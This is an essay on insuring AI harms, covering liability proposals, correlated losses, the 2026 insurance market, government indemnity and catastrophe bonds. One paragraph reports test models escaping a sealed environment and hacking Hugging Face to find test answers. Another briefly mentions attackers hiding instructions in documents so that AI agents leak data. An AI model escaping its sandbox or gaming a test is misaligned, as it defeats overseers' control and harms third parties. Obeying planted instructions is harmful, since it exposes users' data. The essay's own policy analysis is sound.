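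In March 2025, a group advising California on frontier AI suggested in a draft report that insurance could make companies take account of the harm they cause to others. Weil and Arnold (2025) replied in April, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance probably won't do this without liability, because companies have no reason to insure against claims nobody can win. Requiring insurance wouldn't solve this, since insurers would never have to pay for those harms and premiums wouldn't reflect them. Weil and Arnold therefore warn against shielding developers from lawsuits in return for publishing safety information or submitting to outside checks.

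Trout's version of strict liability has a cap, meant to keep the risk insurable. Trout argues that a cap weakens deterrence less than it seems to, since a company can't pay more than it has. That argument is reasonable for ordinary damages but weaker for Weil's plan, which depends on large awards in cases where the company can still pay. In the worked example, a $500 million cap on all damages would block more than half of the punitive award.

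### How insurance could blunt the plan

Weil does not mention Baker in the summary of his paper or in his exchange of comments with Arnold. Applying Baker's research to Weil's plan is therefore an inference, but the research raises a problem for the plan.

Baker (2005), in *Liability Insurance as Tort Regulation*, used interviews with lawyers in Florida and Connecticut to describe six ways insurance shapes tort law in practice:

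1. Insurance is effectively a requirement for being sued, except for the wealthiest people and organizations.
2. Policy limits act as caps on damages.
3. Lawyers shape claims to fit what the policy covers.
4. Insurers handle each case with future cases in mind.
5. Claims adjusters turn complicated legal standards into rules of thumb, such as blaming the rear driver in every rear-end collision.
6. Negotiations over who has insurance, how much, and for what largely determine where tort law operates.

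The second finding is the most awkward for Weil's plan. Baker cites Texas figures for 2002, when only 31 of 9,723 paid liability claims involved a payment above the policy limit. Those payments came to $9 million of the $1.8 billion paid. Baker thinks that the limit becomes an anchor in negotiations and that lawyers on both sides have come to expect settlements within it.

Suppose the developer in the example has a $100 million policy and settles the smaller accident for that amount. The victims receive $80 million more than their loss. That extra payment has an expected value of only $8 million, compared with the roughly $100 million the plan needs. The insurer also pays it, so the developer bears the cost only through later premiums.

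Some of Baker's other findings add to the difficulty because a near miss may look like an ordinary injury claim. In one of his examples, a man hits someone with a baseball bat. The victim's lawyer alleges carelessness because liability insurance usually excludes intentional harm, and the defense lawyer has no reason to object. The lawyers for Weil's drug-trial patients could similarly make a routine negligence claim and accept a quick settlement. The insurer would want to avoid a ruling that exposed its other customers to billion-dollar awards. Unless the patients thought they could collect such an award, neither side would have much reason to investigate what the accident revealed about the AI system.

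Baker's later research suggests that the problem is smaller for the richest developers. In *Where's the Insurance in Mass Tort Litigation?*, Baker (2023) studied cases in which many people sue over the same product or event. The plaintiffs' lawyers do not plan around the defendant's insurance unless the defendant is insolvent. Defendants usually run their own defense and pay settlements from their own funds, then recover what they can from any insurers. Baker also finds a mismatch between companies' product liability and the insurance available for it. Many of the plaintiffs' law firms rely on outside funding that they don't have to repay if they lose.

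A frontier developer with tens of billions of dollars looks much more like these defendants than like a Connecticut driver. Its policy limit would probably not cap what it paid, and outside funding could support a long, expensive lawsuit over a near miss. This favors Weil's proposal for punitive damages, but is less encouraging for the idea that an insurer would supervise the company.

The earlier findings apply better to start-ups and to businesses that deploy other companies' models. They could also apply to a rich developer that puts its risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. Baker cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's controversial argument that corporate groups increasingly do this, which leaves victims with nothing to collect except the subsidiary's insurance.

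### Can a company insure against punitive damages?

Many states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages awarded for a policyholder's own misconduct. A federal appeals court gave the classic explanation in *Northwestern National Casualty v. McNulty* (1962). It reasoned that punishment should fall on the wrongdoer, but insurance would pass the cost to the insurer and then to its other customers. Some states allow such coverage, and others allow it when a company is liable only because of an employee's conduct. Large companies can sometimes avoid the ban by buying policies offshore.

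The ban on insuring punitive damages helps Weil's plan when the developer is rich and its executives take the threat seriously. They know the award will come out of the company's own money, so insurance can't weaken the incentive in the way Baker and Griffith found in shareholder suits. The ban helps much less when the developer is a start-up that could not pay or when its executives are sure nothing will go wrong. Weil most wants insurers involved with those companies. But Baker and Swedloff's rule that insurers do not regulate what they exclude applies here too, because an insurer that never pays punitive damages has little reason to care about the catastrophic risk these companies pose.

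A ban may also be easy to get around. Baker found that settlement practices let plaintiffs turn uninsurable punitive damages into extra compensation, which insurance covers. The insurer would then pay part of the award without having priced the risk or tried to prevent it.

The traditional reason for the ban doesn't fit Weil's proposal very well, since he would apply punitive damages to companies that had not acted maliciously. A legislature that adopted the plan could let insurers cover part of each award and make the developer pay the rest, so both would lose money on each award. Baker and Griffith proposed similar coinsurance for shareholder suits.

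### Geistfeld's objection

The usual argument for strict liability is that negligence may be hard to prove when nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision. Geistfeld accepts that this may be so, but he thinks the argument leaves out the cost of insurance. Many injured people already have health insurance. If the company's liability insurer also compensates them, two policies cover some of the same losses, and people pay for both through their own premiums and the price of the product.

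Strict liability can therefore leave people worse off even if it makes products safer. If it prevented $10 million of injuries a year but added $15 million to the cost of insuring people, they would lose $5 million overall.

Weil does not appear to have replied to Geistfeld, but his other work offers a partial answer. Weil and Arnold would let developers and their customers divide or waive liability by contract, except for harm to outsiders. This would reduce the double coverage among customers. Geistfeld's argument also allows strict liability where the gain in safety is large enough, and Weil is mainly concerned with disasters that health insurance could not come close to covering. The objection therefore seems more serious for everyday injuries than for the catastrophic risks that Weil's plan targets.

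In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) takes a more selective approach to liability, asking what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not make AI financial advisers pay for their clients' market losses, because they can't control the market and such losses are uninsurable. The catastrophes Weil worries about meet only some of these criteria, since developers are in the best position to reduce the risk but nobody can fully insure it.

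### Where the law stands

California's SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state attorney general sue those that didn't. Anthropic opposed an early version and said it would rather the law hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes if their safety plans fell short of best practices. Weil agreed with the emphasis on deterrence but replied that best practices may not be good enough and that it is too late to sue after the worst disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an amended version in September 2024.

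A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law contains none of the three parts of Weil's plan, although its disclosures could help people who sue under existing law. Weil's plan depends heavily on state law, and in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) he opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules.

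In 2026, liability gained support in Washington. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks favored relying on existing liability law over writing new rules. But courts have rarely decided who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful its developer must be. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced models on their makers and users. In October, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) still called for three changes to the law.

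## Whether correlated and catastrophic AI harms can be insured

Trout and Weil both want insurers to cover at least the smaller AI disasters, so their plans depend on how much insurers can pay. AI strains that capacity because one failure could lead to claims on thousands of policies at once, and because a single disaster could cost more than any insurer has.

### Losses with a shared cause

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each to businesses that use AI, and each policy has a 1% chance of a full loss in a year. On average, the insurer will pay ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the yearly total will typically differ from that average by about $31 million (the standard deviation). With $200 million, the insurer could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years.

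Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and only a defect in that model can cause a loss. Each policy still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the average total loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion, and its $200 million would cover only 2% of that. Selling more policies makes total losses more predictable when they are independent, but here it only increases the amount the insurer would owe if the model had a defect.

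Correlation also raises the price. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, $200 million of capital costs $16 million a year and $10 billion costs $800 million. The insurer that needs $10 billion would have to charge several times its expected losses, even though it knows the odds exactly.

Real AI losses will fall somewhere between these extremes. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS compares such a mistake to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one company's faulty software update disabled computers around the world. CSIS also argues that cyber losses are easier to pool than AI losses because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others, but the CrowdStrike example suggests that the two differ only in degree.

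### Baker on insurers and uncertainty

Nobody knows the odds of AI harms. Baker (2021), in *Uncertainty > Risk*, argues that many legal scholars misunderstand how insurance works when they think that unknown odds alone can make a risk uninsurable.

In the textbook account, insurers charge a price fixed in advance to cover defined losses whose total cost they can predict. They therefore need what the economist Frank Knight called "risk", where the odds can be measured, rather than "uncertainty", where they cannot. Tort scholars find this account attractive because accurate premiums would let tort law both deter carelessness and compensate victims.

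The same view gives courts a reason to limit liability. George Priest of Yale blamed the liability insurance crisis of the 1980s on the growth of strict liability, which he thought had made manufacturers' losses too hard to predict. He wanted to restore pre-1960 product liability law. In 1991 California's Supreme Court held, partly because of worries about insurability, that manufacturers need not warn of dangers nobody could have known about.

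Baker's evidence against this view comes from the runoff market. Policies are "in runoff" when an insurer has stopped selling that kind of cover and only has old claims left to pay. The best-known case is Lloyd's of London, where investors called Names had unlimited personal liability for the policies they backed. Policies from decades earlier turned out to cover asbestos injuries and pollution, and by the mid-1990s many Names were defaulting. In 1996 Lloyd's moved its obligations under non-life policies from before 1993 into a new company, Equitas, with £11.1 billion to pay them. Ten years later a Berkshire Hathaway company took on all of Equitas's liabilities in return for its assets.

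Suppose an insurer sold pollution cover in 1970, expecting $50 million of claims, and by 2000 the likely total is $400 million. A runoff specialist might take over the policies for $350 million and agree to pay claims up to $500 million. With 30 years of claims to study, it can estimate the total much better than the original insurer could, and it can invest the money until it has to pay the remaining claims. The original insurer has still lost a great deal, but it now knows roughly how much and can get on with selling other policies.

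The specialist then tries to pay less than it expected. It may offer policyholders or other insurers a lump sum to give up their future claims, which the industry calls a commutation. It can also spread legal work over many similar policies, and it tends to choose riskier investments than ordinary insurers do. Some of the profit may come at policyholders' expense. One insider described a specialist's approach to claims as "Don't answer the phone or, even better, don't have a phone." Baker acknowledges that the confidential interviews and industry workshops he relied on cannot show how common such practices are or whether the market is good for society overall.

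Courts and legislators made companies strictly liable for decades of past asbestos use and hazardous waste, and the liability insurance market survived even though insurers couldn't go back and charge more for the old policies. Baker therefore thinks that judges and legislators can concentrate on who ought to bear a loss and give much less weight to warnings that wider liability will destroy insurance markets. He expects insurers to "continue to muddle through". In a 2020 review for Jotwell, Kenneth Abraham admired the research but suggested that it might be better to keep both pictures of insurance in mind than to discard the old one.

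### How far the asbestos lesson reaches

Baker was writing about older liabilities, so applying this research to AI is an inference. The research is still a good answer to the complaint that AI is too new to price. Baker points out that insurers have sold cyber insurance for more than 20 years without fully understanding the risk.

The research is less reassuring about a sudden catastrophe. Asbestos claims arrived over decades, which gave insurers time to raise premiums on new policies, earn investment returns, negotiate settlements and find new investors. The insurer in the worked example owes $10 billion all at once. It could ask a runoff specialist to take over the policies. The loss would be easier to price after the event, but the specialist would still charge close to the full cost of the claims, and the insurer wouldn't have the money.

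Runoff contracts have the same limitation. The specialist's obligation usually stops at an agreed amount, and the original insurer is responsible for any losses above it, as happened with old policies of the Insurance Company of North America. Lloyd's survived partly because so much of the loss fell on the Names, many of whom went bankrupt.

Baker claims that insurance markets survive legal change, and that one way they can do so is by capping or excluding the worst losses. He doesn't claim that private insurers can pay for everything. A footnote cites the economist Dwight Jaffee's explanation that they generally lack the capital to take on catastrophes in full, which is why governments step in. Baker's claim should reassure a judge who is thinking of widening liability, but it is much less helpful to Trout, who wants insurers to keep a large share of the catastrophic risk so that they have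 a reason to supervise developers.

### The market in 2026

By August 2026, many American insurers had obtained permission to exclude AI but had not necessarily done so. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that had filed for AI exclusions. In April, the technology publication The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January. W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose coverage because of an accusation alone. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

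Most existing policies neither mention nor exclude AI. This "silent" coverage probably includes many AI losses that insurers haven't charged for. In July, AIUC, the start-up where Trout works, published a report with co-authors from Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other organizations. They estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent and unpriced. AIUC benefits from that message, but a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market found that insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI.

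Businesses can't count on silent coverage, because they may not learn what it covers until they make a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Lloyd's faced a similar problem with cyber losses, and in 2019 it began telling its underwriters to state in each policy whether such losses were covered. CSIS wants American insurers to do the same for AI.

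Explicit AI insurance exists, but the policies are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a copyright case, and is paying it from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are in-house insurers that mostly pay claims with the company's own money. Trout would not accept captives under an insurance mandate.

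In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. The harm was minor, but the incident showed how unclear it is whether a victim would be compensated. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI under which it could claim. Cyber policies may not cover a similar attack if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor, since a rogue AI agent is neither.

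CSIS describes all this as a retreat that threatens to slow the adoption of AI. Abraham and Sharkey are more optimistic, pointing to existing silent coverage and the growth of cyber insurance. They also want courts to consider different kinds of AI liability separately, so that trouble insuring one kind need not affect the rules for another, such as bodily injury. CSIS concedes that the new products partly support their optimism, but worries that the market will take too long to develop. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS study and developed the plan for licensed private certifiers that the study recommends.

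CSIS's most pessimistic evidence is an analysis, adapted from work by Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight common kinds of corporate insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given risk. For instance, employment policies cover discrimination by AI hiring tools, and cyber policies cover privacy breaches involving AI.

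*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently classified each combination, mostly from public documents. The study found that insurers are specializing by type of risk, which suggests that they are neither simply retreating nor simply expanding. Munich Re focuses on models whose performance declines over time, Armilla on false outputs, and Coalition on deepfake fraud. The study measures what insurers say they cover, not what they pay, and its count of covered risks is an upper bound.

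Leung and colleagues also examined three kinds of risk that ordinary private insurance handles badly. Some AI agents can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages to outsiders, which lets an attacker steal data by hiding instructions in a document. The researchers think businesses should fix this before insuring it. Companies that lie about their use of AI pose an old problem, since insurers have long excluded deliberate wrongdoing. Only the third risk, the dependence of many businesses on the same few AI models, seemed new to them. This fits Abraham and Sharkey's advice to consider AI risks separately. Many ordinary AI claims look insurable, but the shared failure in the worked example is hard to insure.

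### What governments can add

Baker and Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, compare six insurance markets in *The Government Behind Insurance Governance* (2022) to study what happens when private insurers need help. They group government support into three kinds: regulating the risky activity, investing public money to reduce the risk, and sharing the losses. Private arrangements struggled when a market grew too big for informal coordination or when the worst possible losses increased. Some governments mainly wanted to keep businesses running, while others focused on containing the danger.

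Baker and Shortland apply these lessons to ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, paid a $4.4 million ransom that its insurance covered. Such payments help a business reopen but encourage more attacks. An insurer that refuses to pay ransoms may lose customers to one that does, and insurers cannot arrest the criminals. Baker and Shortland discuss the merits and hazards of asking governments to step in.

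Baker and Shortland's three categories also fit current proposals for AI, though this is an inference. Licensing certifiers would be a form of regulation. A public database of AI incidents, which CSIS wants the federal government to build, would be an investment in reducing risk. CSIS also proposes that the government share the losses from AI catastrophes. *Underwriting the state*, a newsletter article by mablong, cites Baker and Shortland's work while arguing that insurers and reinsurers (which insure other insurers) are the closest regulators of AI in Australia's critical infrastructure.

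CSIS's plan for sharing losses has three layers, like the American system for nuclear accidents. The AIUC report sketches possible amounts, with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and government money only above that. In the worked example, private cover would pay the first $500 million of the $10 billion loss and the pool would pay the rest. If the pool worked like the nuclear one, it would collect much of its money after the accident, so nobody would have to keep $10 billion idle, but developers would owe the money just when a disaster had damaged their whole industry.

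The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

CSIS overlooks the government layer's effect on behavior when it says the layer would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. Woods (2023), in *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature*, objected to a similar plan for cyber losses because companies do business online with or without insurance, and because government support could weaken insurers' efforts to improve security. The first point seems to apply to frontier developers too, since OpenAI has very little insurance for its size. CSIS's warning that uninsurable activities are effectively prohibited is more convincing for small suppliers, whose customers often demand proof of insurance.

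### Trout's government indemnity

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government replace private insurers in the top layer, covering disasters too large for them to insure and charging developers for the coverage. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee would be due before any harm occurred. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, for example, would justify a fee of $100 million.

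The government would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey would estimate how likely each one was. The respondents would include independent experts and AI developers, who know the most about their own systems but have a reason to understate the danger. To counter this, Trout proposes a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answers and predict what others will say. They are then rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

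If 30% of respondents say the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000, but respondents predicted on average that only 20% would say so, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. The method relies on the fact that people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do. They should therefore expect others to underestimate its popularity, and can earn the most by reporting it honestly if most other people are honest too.

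Trout would make independent experts the great majority of respondents, fine anyone who colluded, and perhaps ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching scheme that favors projects with many backers. Under the standard formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no matching funds.

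Trout concedes that a government could not pay compensation after human extinction either. The fee could still discourage dangerous projects because developers would pay it in advance, and in that respect it is more like a tax than insurance. The survey is a bigger weakness because it rewards people based on how their answers compare with other people's and never checks those answers against what happens. If most experts share the same mistake, the fee will be wrong. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

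It is also unclear how much a developer could save by being careful. Trout criticizes the government's nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. But Trout's sample survey question covers only the likelihood of a disaster for a given amount of computing power. Trout mentions individual fees, but these would reward safety only if the survey also covered each developer's precautions.

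### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also take on some of the risk directly. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modeled on those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes toward the damage. Otherwise, investors get it back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside in advance, payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent, as it does with ordinary insurance.

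The commentary assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money to disasters each year and would demand a return of 10–14%. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise roughly $350 million to $500 million. Regulation and growing confidence might eventually increase that amount to $3–5 billion. In the worked example, $500 million would cover only 5% of the $10 billion loss.

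Bondholders would have less opportunity than an insurer to inspect a developer, so AI Frontiers' plan depends on an independent safety index. Developers with better scores would pay investors less. No such index exists yet, although several organizations test models for dangerous capabilities.

Choosing when the bonds should pay is also difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might not correspond to real harm. The bonds could instead pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a certain level, though careful developers would then share the cost of the failures of careless ones.

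Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares just as investors in AI catastrophe bonds lost their money. They could hedge by betting against those shares, but this would add to the cost. The commentary argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger would appear to be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't trust the payout rules or already owned enough technology stock.
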